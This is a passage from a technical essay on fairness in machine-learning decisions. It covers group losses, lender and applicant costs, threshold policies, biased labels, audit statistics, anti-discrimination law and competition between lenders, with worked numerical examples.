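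√( average over groups of [C + ln(40 × n × √m)] / (2 × α × m) ),

where n is the number of groups, m is the size of each group's sample, and C measures how far training moved the model from a starting point chosen without these data. For the worst half of two groups with 1,000 people each, the limit is 8.9 points even if C is zero. An observed value of 0.20 could therefore be as high as 0.29 in reality. If one group has 1,900 people and the other 100, and both count equally, the limit rises to 18.9 points.

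The experiments by Atbir and colleagues use the true labels as groups, so they don't compare groups of people. With two labels, the group losses correspond to the two kinds of mistake, and focusing training on the worst cases had an unpredictable effect on the labels' error rates. It brought them closer together on some datasets and settings but pushed them further apart on others. A developer can't use the bound to choose a setting, because the bound is always tightest for the ordinary average.

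### When the groups are clients

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one shared model. Each client trains on its own records and shares only model updates. Researchers in this field often call a model fair if its loss is similar for every client. All three training aims also apply here, with each client as a group.

This kind of fairness is easy to confuse with fairness between groups of people, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose two banks share a model, and each has 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. The model is wrong about 10 applicants at each bank, so the banks' losses are equal. If all 20 mistakes are about members of group B, the error rate is 0% in A and 20% in B. Conversely, if the model makes 5 mistakes about each group at the first bank and 15 about each at the second, both groups have an error rate of 20%, but the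 banks' error rates are 10% and 30%.

Even if each bank serves only one group, so that client losses equal group losses, the banks may use the shared scores differently. In the earlier example with calibrated scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, both groups have the same squared loss. If group A's bank lends to applicants who score above 0.6 and group B's bank to those who score above 0.4, both lend to 50% of their applicants. If the banks swap thresholds, group A's bank lends to 80% and group B's to 20%, although the shared model and its losses are unchanged.

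## Whose loss is it, and which kind of fairness matters?

A training loss usually measures the decision-maker's mistakes, while the person being judged cares about the decision. If a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have defaulted, its prediction is correct, so the 0-1 loss is zero, but the applicant still doesn't get the loan.

Suppose refusing an applicant who would repay costs the bank 1 in lost interest, and a default costs it 4. Applicants only want the money, so their loss is 1 if they are refused and 0 if they get a loan. Each group has 100 applicants. The last column shows what would happen if the bank made 20 more loans in group B.

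| | Cost to bank | Cost to applicant | Group A | Group B | Group B with 20 more loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a repayer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Refusal of a repayer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Loan to a defaulter | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Refusal of a defaulter | 0 | 1 | 35 | 55 | 40 |
| **Average cost to the bank** | | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| **Average cost to applicants** | | | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

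Under its original decisions, the bank loses the same amount in both groups, and its error rate is 15% in both. But applicants in group B lose more on average than those in group A. The extra loans would equalize the applicants' average losses but nearly triple the bank's loss in group B. Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons matters for fairness, or whether either does.

### Can one loss cover both sides?

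Williamson and Menon could reply that the bank has chosen the wrong loss, since they want the loss to capture everything relevant except fairness. They also note that welfare-based definitions have the same form, with benefits as negative losses. The mathematics allows the loss to include the applicant's interests. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) proves that for yes-or-no decisions, a benefit function that is linear in the decision can give the four outcomes any values.

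The bank and the applicants want different things. The applicants' loss in the table is lowest if the bank lends to everyone, so the bank can't train on that loss alone. Adding the two losses gives 0.75 in group A and 0.95 in group B. Even if these totals were equal, a low loss for the bank could offset a high loss for the applicants.

*Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) uses separate functions for the decision-maker's cost and the individual's welfare. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, developers typically optimize for accuracy and efficiency instead, so in practice the loss whose average they could compare across groups measures prediction error.

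Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, warn about risk measures, which Williamson and Menon borrowed from finance. A low value doesn't guarantee a small difference in utility between groups, because the measure combines the groups into one number that depends heavily on their sizes.

### Equal rates as an aim in themselves

A refusal can be correct and still belong to a pattern that many people find unjust. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that discrimination is morally serious because it is systematic. One prejudiced manager can treat a person unfairly, but the person may also face barriers across a whole occupation, or live in a society organized around a trait such as gender. This argument supports equal access, because if all banks rely on similar records, people whom one bank refuses can't simply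 go to another, however accurate each bank's predictions are.

The case for equalized odds, meaning equal error rates across groups among repayers and among defaulters, takes the applicant's point of view. An applicant who would repay wants to know the chance of being wrongly refused, whereas a loan officer wants to know how far to trust a score. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) mentions this as an existing explanation of the COMPAS dispute: equalized odds reflects the view of the person being classified, and calibration reflects the view of the person using the classification.

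They argue that only an equally large gap in the quality that matters can justify a gap in decisions, and they call any excess "disparity amplification". If the labels record that quality accurately, equalized odds prevents amplification, because by the earlier formula the gap in selection rates is never larger than the gap in base rates. Predictive parity sets no such limit. If half of each group would repay and a bank lends to a random 99% of group A and a random 1% of group B, predictive parity holds, because in both groups half of the borrowers and half of the people refused would repay.

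But Yeom and Tschantz don't recommend forcing a model to pass these tests. They think this would only treat a symptom, and would rather use a failed test as a reason to investigate.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fairness usually means applying the same standard to everyone, and that forcing rates to be equal can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A judge, for instance, can detain a defendant before trial. If detention does harm c to society and preventing a violent crime is worth b, then detaining someone with a risk r of committing one has an expected benefit of r × b. This exceeds the harm if r is above c/b. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%.

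In the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. If judges detain every defendant above a 25% risk threshold, the false positive rate is much higher for Black defendants. The least harmful way to equalize the rates is to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the surrounding argument.) Judges would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk, which means detaining five people to prevent one crime, and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harm from these releases would fall mainly on Black communities.

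Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates gives developers an incentive to collect better data about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates needn't come from poor data, and that a developer can equalize false positive rates by discarding information. In their model of violent reoffending, a randomly chosen reoffender ranked above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. They then made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by grouping people with low and high risks and giving them all the group's average. The false positive rates became equal once the figure for Black defendants had dropped from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance.

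This criticism applies to every measure computed from the table of outcomes, including the error rate, so it counts against equal 0-1 loss as well as equalized odds.

A medical example in the paper's later, expanded version avoids the conflict between defendants and the public. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from the age, body mass index and race of about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian patients would then miss a test worth having, and some white patients would take one that isn't worth the trouble. The expanded paper also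 proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

The argument is strongest where the same person bears the costs and gets the benefits, as in screening. A bank, however, sets its threshold by its own costs. With the costs in the table above, it should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 80%. Suppose a default also costs the borrower 2, in fees and a damaged credit record. An applicant then gains from a loan if the probability is above 50%, so the bank turns down everyone between 50% and 80% even though they would benefit. If more of these people are in group B, the common threshold harms that group more. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank's best threshold may not be society's, and that different costs can justify different thresholds, such as for defendants who are single parents.

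Using the same threshold for everyone also guarantees little if the scores leave out relevant facts. Suppose a bank scores people only by neighbourhood, and most members of group B live where 70% of applicants would repay. The scores can be perfectly calibrated, yet with a threshold of 80% the bank refuses everyone in those neighbourhoods. Had it looked at incomes and debts, it might have found that half of the applicants had a 95% chance of repaying and half a 45% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example, based on the illegal practice of redlining, to show that calibration is not enough. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and keeping that task separate from choosing a policy.

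### What the decisions are worth to people

Another approach compares how much people in each group gain or lose. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) assign a utility to each of the four outcomes and ask when equal average utility is equivalent to a familiar fairness criterion. The answer depends on the utilities and on which people are averaged over. For the equivalence to hold, the relevant utilities must be the same in both groups.

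| Average taken over | Condition on the utilities | Equal average utility means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | repayers and defaulters value a loan equally, and a refusal equally, but a loan and a refusal differ | demographic parity |
| Repayers | a loan and a refusal differ in value | equal opportunity |
| Repayers and defaulters separately | a loan and a refusal differ in value for each | equalized odds |
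| People who get loans | a loan differs in value between repayers and defaulters | predictive parity |
| Everyone | all correct decisions have one value and all wrong decisions another | equal error rates |

The last row is not among their results, but it can be derived in the same way. An earlier section derives the conditions for equal opportunity and equalized odds. The first row uses the same formula, with the selection rate in place of the true positive rate. For predictive parity, the average value of a loan to borrowers is its value to a defaulter plus the share of borrowers who repay times the extra value to a repayer.

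As the table shows, a bank that adopts equal opportunity for men and women makes three moral assumptions: a loan is worth the same to both groups, only repayers have a claim to one, and equality is the right goal even if it leaves both groups worse off. Equal error rates measure the applicants' welfare only if defaulters value a refusal as much as repayers value a loan, an assumption that fits the bank's interests better than the applicants'.

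Comparing utilities can also show differences between groups that don't appear in selection rates. In a college example by Fadina and Schmidt, completing a degree is worth 170,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing. Suppose the college admits 80% of each group, but the share of admitted students who finish is 20 percentage points lower in one group. Demographic parity holds, but the average benefit differs by 27,200.

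Equal utility may not be the right goal either. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some severe side effects. They measure the harm in lost years of healthy life: 0 for a cure without side effects, 0.4 for no treatment and 0.8 for a cure with side effects. Treatment is then worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. If fewer patients in a minority group reach 50%, demographic parity forces the hospital to treat some minority patients below that threshold. A patient with a 30% chance would lose 0.56 years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it. Parity also pushes the hospital to leave some majority patients untreated who would benefit, so both groups can end up worse off. Baumann and colleagues suggest other aims that avoid this, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

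Heidari and colleagues reject equality as the only standard for a similar reason. They ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they will take, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is equal, but four of the five do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02. They score a model by raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and averaging the results, so a gain counts for less the more a person already has. With a power of one half, the second model scores 0.996 and the first 0.894. In their experiments, requiring a higher score reduced accuracy but also brought the groups' false positive and false negative rates closer together.

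These comparisons all depend on someone's estimate of what a decision is worth. Heidari and colleagues use a benefit function that ranks a loan to someone who will default as the best outcome for an applicant, because the decision is better than the true label warrants. Blandin and Kash count the same loan as a harm because the borrower will default. Choosing one view over the other can reverse a conclusion. In the table at the start of this section, the 20 extra loans lowered the average cost to applicants in group B from 0.65 to 0.45. If a default costs the borrower 2, the same loans raise that average from 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.55 in group A. In that case, a regulator who required equal selection rates to help group B would have harmed it and widened the gap between the groups.

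A regulator can do harm even if every loan benefits the borrower. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, study what happens when the regulator's assumed utilities differ from the real ones, which they consider unavoidable. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of group A and 60% of group B, and the regulator assumes that all loans are worth the same. Group A then looks disadvantaged. But if a loan is really worth 2 to people in A and 1 to people in B, the average benefits are 1.0 and 0.6, and B is worse off. If the bank equalizes the selection rates at 55%, B's average falls to 0.55. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that, in their model, a constraint helps the disadvantaged group as long as the regulator has correctly identified that group, even if the assumed utilities are inexact.

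### When the labels are wrong

Most of the measures discussed so far assume that the recorded labels are true. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. A low loss means only that a model predicts the recorded labels well, as in the earlier example of police searches.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a widely used American algorithm, examined by Obermeyer and others in 2019, meant to find patients with high medical needs. It used the cost of their care as a proxy for need, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Such a model can have a perfect loss. Suppose each group has 100 patients, 50 of whom are seriously ill. All 50 have high recorded costs in group A, but only 30 do in group B, because the other 20 received little care.

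| | Group A | Group B, model predicts costs perfectly | Group B, model finds everyone who is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients offered extra help | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Error rate against recorded costs | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Error rate against actual illness | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Measured against the records, the model that predicts costs perfectly has equal losses across groups and satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, although it misses 40% of the seriously ill patients in group B. The better model looks unfair when its error rate is calculated from the same records. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the new records would contain the same error.

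Errors in the features are easier to correct if the labels are accurate. For example, because of the racial disparity in drug arrests, past arrests can exaggerate a Black defendant's risk. A model that is given the defendant's race can learn to give those arrests less weight. But if the label is also a biased record of arrests, the model has no accurate outcomes from which to learn that correction.

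A decision can also cause the label that seems to justify it. Blandin and Kash describe people who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend and the judge imprisons them, the prediction comes true. They then don't count as deserving a favourable decision, so equal opportunity doesn't cover them. Blandin and Kash would instead count people as deserving if some available decision would have been good for both them and the decision-maker.

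In the medical example, demographic parity detects the problem, because the model helps 50 patients in one group and 30 in the other. Yeom and Tschantz explain that demographic parity is the right test if the groups don't differ in the quality that matters, because any gap in decisions is then amplification. If the labels are accurate, a gap may be justified, and equalized odds is the better test. People who agree about fairness can therefore choose different tests because they hold different beliefs about the data. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and propose a test with an adjustable setting for how biased the labels are.

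The records alone can't determine that setting, but outside evidence can sometimes help. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research that compared arrests for violent crime with victims' reports and with what people admitted about their own offences. The racial mix was similar in all three, which suggests that violent arrests are a less biased label than drug arrests. For loans, a missed payment is close to the event the bank wants to predict.

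## What should an audit measure, and what can it certify?

An audit should measure decisions about people at the threshold in use, because equal losses don't guarantee equal treatment. It can certify only that particular rates differ between groups by no more than a stated amount in a stated population. For that claim to be credible, the auditor has to specify the decision and the criterion before looking at the results. Otherwise someone can try several thresholds and criteria and report one that the model passes.

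### What each measure needs

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. The auditor should examine the invitations rather than the scores. The auditor writes down the score threshold for an invitation, who counts as an applicant and how large a gap is acceptable, then picks a fairness criterion. The choice of criterion depends on the moral and factual questions in the previous section, and it determines which data the auditor has to collect.

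| Measure | Decisions | True labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | yes | no | no |
| Predictive parity | yes | only for people selected | no |
| True and false positive rates, error rates | yes | for everyone | no |
| Log loss, squared loss, calibration | no | for everyone | yes |

Every measure also requires knowing each person's group, even if the model doesn't use it. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes, simulates a model that uses the group and gives the two groups average scores 10.5 points apart. A second model uses a stand-in, such as a postcode, instead of the group itself, and the gap grows to 14.7 points. The second model also omits a direct measure of ability, so the missing group may not explain the whole increase. An auditor who checked only the list of inputs would find nothing wrong with the second model.

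### When only accepted people have outcomes

A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank in the first section lent to 58 of 100 applicants in group A, and 48 of them repaid. If the auditor knows nothing about the other 42, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The true positive rate is then between 53% and 100%, the false positive rate between 19% and 100%, and the error rate between 10% and 52%.

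If an audit leaves out refused applicants, any bank appears to satisfy equal opportunity, because everyone who remains got a loan and the true positive rate is 100% in every group. A loss computed only on borrowers has a similar defect, because it leaves out every mistake about applicants the bank refused.

An audit can still measure predictive parity, because it concerns only people who got loans. It can also measure calibration above the threshold, provided the bank decides by the score alone. If loan officers also use their own judgement, the borrowers with a given score may not be typical of all applicants with that score.

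To estimate the other rates, the bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants it refused. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants from one group, lends to 580 and gets repaid by 480. It then lends to 42 of the 420 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 12 repay. This suggests that about 120 of the 420 would have repaid, so the true positive rate of the bank's rule is about 480 out of 600, or 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 73% to 88%. The experiment also leaves the bank with 30 bad loans, and the bank has to repeat it for the other group.

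### How precise is the result?

Suppose the employer's model screens 500 men and 500 women, and 100 in each group would do the job well. It invites 250 men, 80 of whom would do well, and 200 women, 70 of whom would. If these applicants are a random sample of the people who might apply, each gap has a margin of error. For rates a and b, measured on n(A) and n(B) people, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n(A) + b(1 − b) / n(B) ).

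| | Men | Women | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (500 people per group) | 50% | 40% | 10 ± 6 |
| True positive rate (100 per group) | 80% | 70% | 10 ± 12 |
| False positive rate (400 per group) | 42.5% | 32.5% | 10 ± 7 |
| Error rate (500 per group) | 38% | 32% | 6 ± 6 |

The first three gaps are all 10 points, but the gap in true positive rates has an interval from −2 to 22 points, because only suitable applicants, a fifth of the total, count towards it. The auditor can't conclude that the model violates equal opportunity. The auditor also can't certify that the model satisfies it to within 5 points, because the whole interval would have to lie between −5 and 5. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 570 suitable applicants per group, or about 2,850 applicants per group in total.

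The model selects men more often than women, but it is also wrong about men more often, so men fare better by selection rate and worse by error rate.

Comparing many groups creates false alarms. Ten groups make 45 pairs, so even if all ten had the same true rate, about two of the 95% intervals for the difference between two groups' rates would exclude zero.

A single fairness measurement can be unstable. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) tested several fairness methods on the German Credit data, with age as the sensitive attribute, across 10,000 different splits into training and test sets. The measured violation of equal opportunity varied more than the accuracy did.

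Their remedy is to treat the four counts in each group's table of outcomes as evidence about four unknown shares. They start with a prior, which expresses what the auditor believes about the shares before seeing the data, update it with the observed counts, and simulate many possible tables. Each simulated table gives a value for every measure, so the auditor can estimate how likely several gaps are to be within tolerance at once.

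In the hiring example, a flat prior gives a 95% probability that men's true positive rate really is higher, and a 79% probability that the gap exceeds 5 points. These figures come from the simulated shares. Barrainkua and colleagues also draw a new sample from each set of shares, which widens the spread by about 40%. Their method gives a probability of about 87% that men would come out ahead in another audit of the same size, which is a different question from whether men's rate really is higher.

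Barrainkua and colleagues also correct for cross-validation, in which developers train a model several times, each time holding out a different part of the data for testing. With ten parts, each person is tested once, but the training sets overlap, so the ten results aren't independent. To correct for this, they add up the ten tables and divide by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results. With a common estimate of ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 people count as 526. The 12-point margin for true positive rates would grow to 16 points.

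### What the law asks for

The best-known legal test in the United States is the 80% rule for selection rates mentioned earlier, also called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and is only a screening benchmark. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count as evidence if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small.

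In the hiring example, the ratio is 40/50, or exactly 0.80, so the employer just passes. It would fail if it had invited one fewer woman. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.92, so the data don't show whether the model's true ratio is at least 0.80. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. An employer that invites 90% of men and 75% of women passes with an invitation ratio of 0.83, but it rejects women 2.5 times as often as men.

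The rule's legal status changed on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines were unconstitutional. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group.) The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

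The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has taken its guidance on hiring algorithms off its website and planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers therefore still have reason to measure selection rates, but they have less official guidance on how to defend a gap.

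New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion. The city's rules require an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules set no pass mark, and the calculation doesn't use true labels.

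The median can be far from the threshold an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio at the median is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes many systems for employment, credit, insurance, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Providers of these systems have to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties start later than the Act itself, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them further. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups, so the provider or auditor has to choose them.

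None of these rules requires a test for equal group loss. A provider could report such a test under the EU Act, but would still have to show that it detects the discrimination in question.

### Equally accurate models that choose different people

A model's loss matters at a later stage of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel wants a low bar for the employer's defence and specific evidence for the plaintiff's alternative.

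Such alternatives can exist because two models can have the same loss but make different decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group would do it well.

| | Model 1, men | Model 1, women | Model 2, men | Model 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, would do well | 36 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Invited, would do badly | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 28% | 40% | 40% |
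| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both models invite 80 people, 60 of whom would do well, and both have equal group losses. But the selection ratio is 0.54 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2. An employer who compared only the models' losses would have no reason to notice this difference or to prefer Model 2.

Developers can look for such models by varying the features, the settings or the random starting point of training. Among the models whose loss is close to the lowest, they then choose the one with the smallest selection gap. They can also penalize the gap directly. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on income data, a medium penalty removed most of the selection gap but slightly raised both error rates. Whether such a model counts as "equally effective" depends on how much extra error is tolerable.

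Accurate prediction leaves less room for this search. If two models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so two models with 20% error rates can disagree about at most 40% of people, and two with 1% error rates about at most 2%.

A large search can also find a model that looks fair only by luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 models that all have a true selection gap of 10 points, each on a separate sample of 500 people per group. The smallest measured gap would be about 2 points on average. Models tested on the same people tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The developer therefore has to measure the chosen model again on new data.

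The search also carries a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts agreed, an employer who chose a model because it narrowed a racial gap could face a claim from people the previous model would have selected.

### When a person makes the final decision

A fair model can lead to unfair decisions if a loan officer or judge acts on its output. The earlier model satisfies equalized odds because it recommends 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. But 50% of group A and only 20% of group B would repay, so among the people it recommends, 82% would repay in group A and 53% in group B. A loan officer who knows this, and for whom a loan is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 60%, will accept the recommendations for group A and reject them all for group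 B. The final decisions then have a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 0% in group B.

Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, proved that this conflict is general. Their first condition, fair treatment, extends equalized odds to classifiers with any number of outputs. It requires each output to be about equally likely in every group among people with the same true label. Their second condition, rational fairness, requires that a decision-maker who sees both the output and the person's group can ignore the group and still decide almost as well, for every finite set of possible actions and every way of valuing their results.

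With two possible labels, both conditions can hold only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the features distinguish positives from negatives perfectly. The theorem also covers approximate fairness. Suppose that, among people with the same label, each output is at most 5% more likely in one group than in another, and that ignoring the group raises the loss by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, unless perfect prediction is possible, the groups' base rates differ by a factor of at most 1.22, and so do their shares of people with negative labels.

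The conflict in the theorem arises only for some ways of valuing the results, so not every decision-maker will discriminate. In the example, an officer who lends above 50% would follow all the recommendations. The theorem also assumes that people use the information rationally. Someone who acts on the output alone preserves equalized odds, so hiding the group might help, unless a name or an address reveals it.

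An auditor needs a record of both the model's recommendations and the final decisions. If the recommendations satisfy the fairness criterion but the decisions don't, the disparity arises in how people use the model, and retraining it on a fairer loss may not help. ProPublica's COMPAS figures, for example, cover only the model's output.

### When applicants can go to several lenders

Every lender can pass a fairness audit even when the market as a whole would fail one. An applicant with several possible lenders needs only one approval, so *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) takes the applicants who would repay and compares the share in each group who get at least one offer.

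Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, two lenders each refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay, so both lenders satisfy equal opportunity. For group A, each lender has its own data and model, and their mistakes are independent. Both refuse the same applicant who would repay 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time, so that applicant has a 96% chance of at least one offer. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so they buy the same model from a third company and refuse the same people. An applicant in group B who would repay therefore has an 80% chance of at least one offer.

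In general, if the two lenders refuse shares β₁ and β₂ of repayers, the gap is

√( β₁(1 − β₁) ) × √( β₂(1 − β₂) ) × |ρ(A) − ρ(B)|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about repayers in a group. In the example, ρ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, which gives 16 points. The worst case is 20 points, when the lenders never refuse the same repayer in one group and always do in the other. More accurate lenders reduce this limit, since it can't exceed the smaller of their two refusal rates.

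A gap can also arise when lenders serve different people. If both lenders serve everyone in group A, but each member of group B has access to only one, the chances of an offer are again 96% for group A and 80% for group B.

Making each lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose two lenders each refuse 30% of repayers in group A, independently of each other, and both use a shared model that refuses 9% of repayers in group B. Each lender violates equal opportunity by 21 points, but 91% of repayers in both groups get at least one offer. If a regulator makes each lender refuse 20% of repayers in both groups, without changing how their mistakes overlap, each lender's gap disappears. But 96% of repayers in group A now get an offer, compared with 80% in group B, so the market has a 16-point gap.

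Gradwohl and colleagues also ran experiments on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, and found that fairness adjustments often increased the gap in access to at least one offer. To detect this, an auditor would need decisions from several lenders about the same applicants. Each lender's selection rates and losses, measured separately, don't show how the refusals overlap.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

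Matsui Smola and Smola proved that an audit can't certify that groups are alike in every respect a criterion could measure, even if it covers the final decisions, has plenty of data, and finds no violation of any criterion on its list. However long the list is, a criterion that isn't on it can fail.

In their framework, a criterion is a function of a person's features, and it holds if its average is the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. The small example below has 100 people in each group and uses scores as the only feature.

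| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Group B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier selects 50% of each, so it meets the criteria of equal average scores and equal selection rates. But if the threshold rises to 0.7, the selection rates are 25% and 40%.

The same thing can happen with any finite number of criteria, m. Each criterion is one equation that the difference between the groups must satisfy, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 100% is another. If the auditor divides people into m + 2 sets by their features, there are more unknowns than equations, so it is always possible to move some people between sets without changing any of the measured averages. This requires features with infinitely many possible values, so that there are always enough sets.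 With only four possible scores, equal selection rates at three thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) are enough to guarantee that the two groups have the same distribution of scores.

The other half of the theorem identifies a criterion that fails. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each criterion as a vector and the difference between the groups as another vector, δ. A criterion holds if its vector is perpendicular to δ. If δ isn't zero, the criterion whose vector points along δ must fail, and that vector is perpendicular to the vector of every criterion on the list. They assume that the groups' features have different distributions and that the vectors come from a characteristic kernel. A kernel measures similarity between people, and a characteristic one is detailed enough that δ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Unlike the impossibility results by Kleinberg and colleagues,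 the theorem doesn't require different base rates.

This objection to audits is weaker than it may seem. The failed criterion might reflect only that one group is older on average, which may not matter for the decision. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether it matters depends on the application. A list can also certify a limited class of criteria. As shown earlier, equal base rates, selection rates and error rates are enough to satisfy every criterion based on the table of outcomes. They don't certify what would happen at another threshold, or which members of a group are misclassified.

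Longer lists do limit how different the groups can be. The best m criteria measure the m directions in which the data vary most, much as principal component analysis does. If all of them hold, the length of δ is at most

2 × √λ,

where λ is the variance in the next direction, the first one that the list leaves out. If λ is 0.0001, for example, no criterion whose vector has length 1 can show a gap of more than 0.02. In a typical case where the variance in direction j falls as 1/j², doubling the number of criteria roughly halves the limit. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria.

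However, this guarantee doesn't directly limit gaps in decisions. The usual kernels represent smooth functions, but a decision jumps at its threshold, so two groups can be close by this measure and still have a larger gap in selection rates. The limit also assumes that the criteria hold exactly. If m perpendicular criteria of length 1 each hold only to within a tolerance ε, the limit becomes √(4λ + m × ε²). With four criteria, a tolerance of 0.05 and the same λ, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and beyond some point only more precise measurements improve the guarantee.

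For calibrated scores, passing more tests also forces better prediction when base rates differ. If such a score meets the best m criteria for equalized odds at every threshold, its average distance from the true label is, in each group, at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × the base-rate gap).

With a base-rate gap of 30 points, 99 criteria lower this limit to 0.33, and about 1,100 lower it to 0.1. A model that can't predict that well must fail at least one of the tests, so Matsui Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria that suit the setting instead of using as many as possible. They suggest that equal error rates for each label may matter most in criminal justice, and equal selection rates in hiring.
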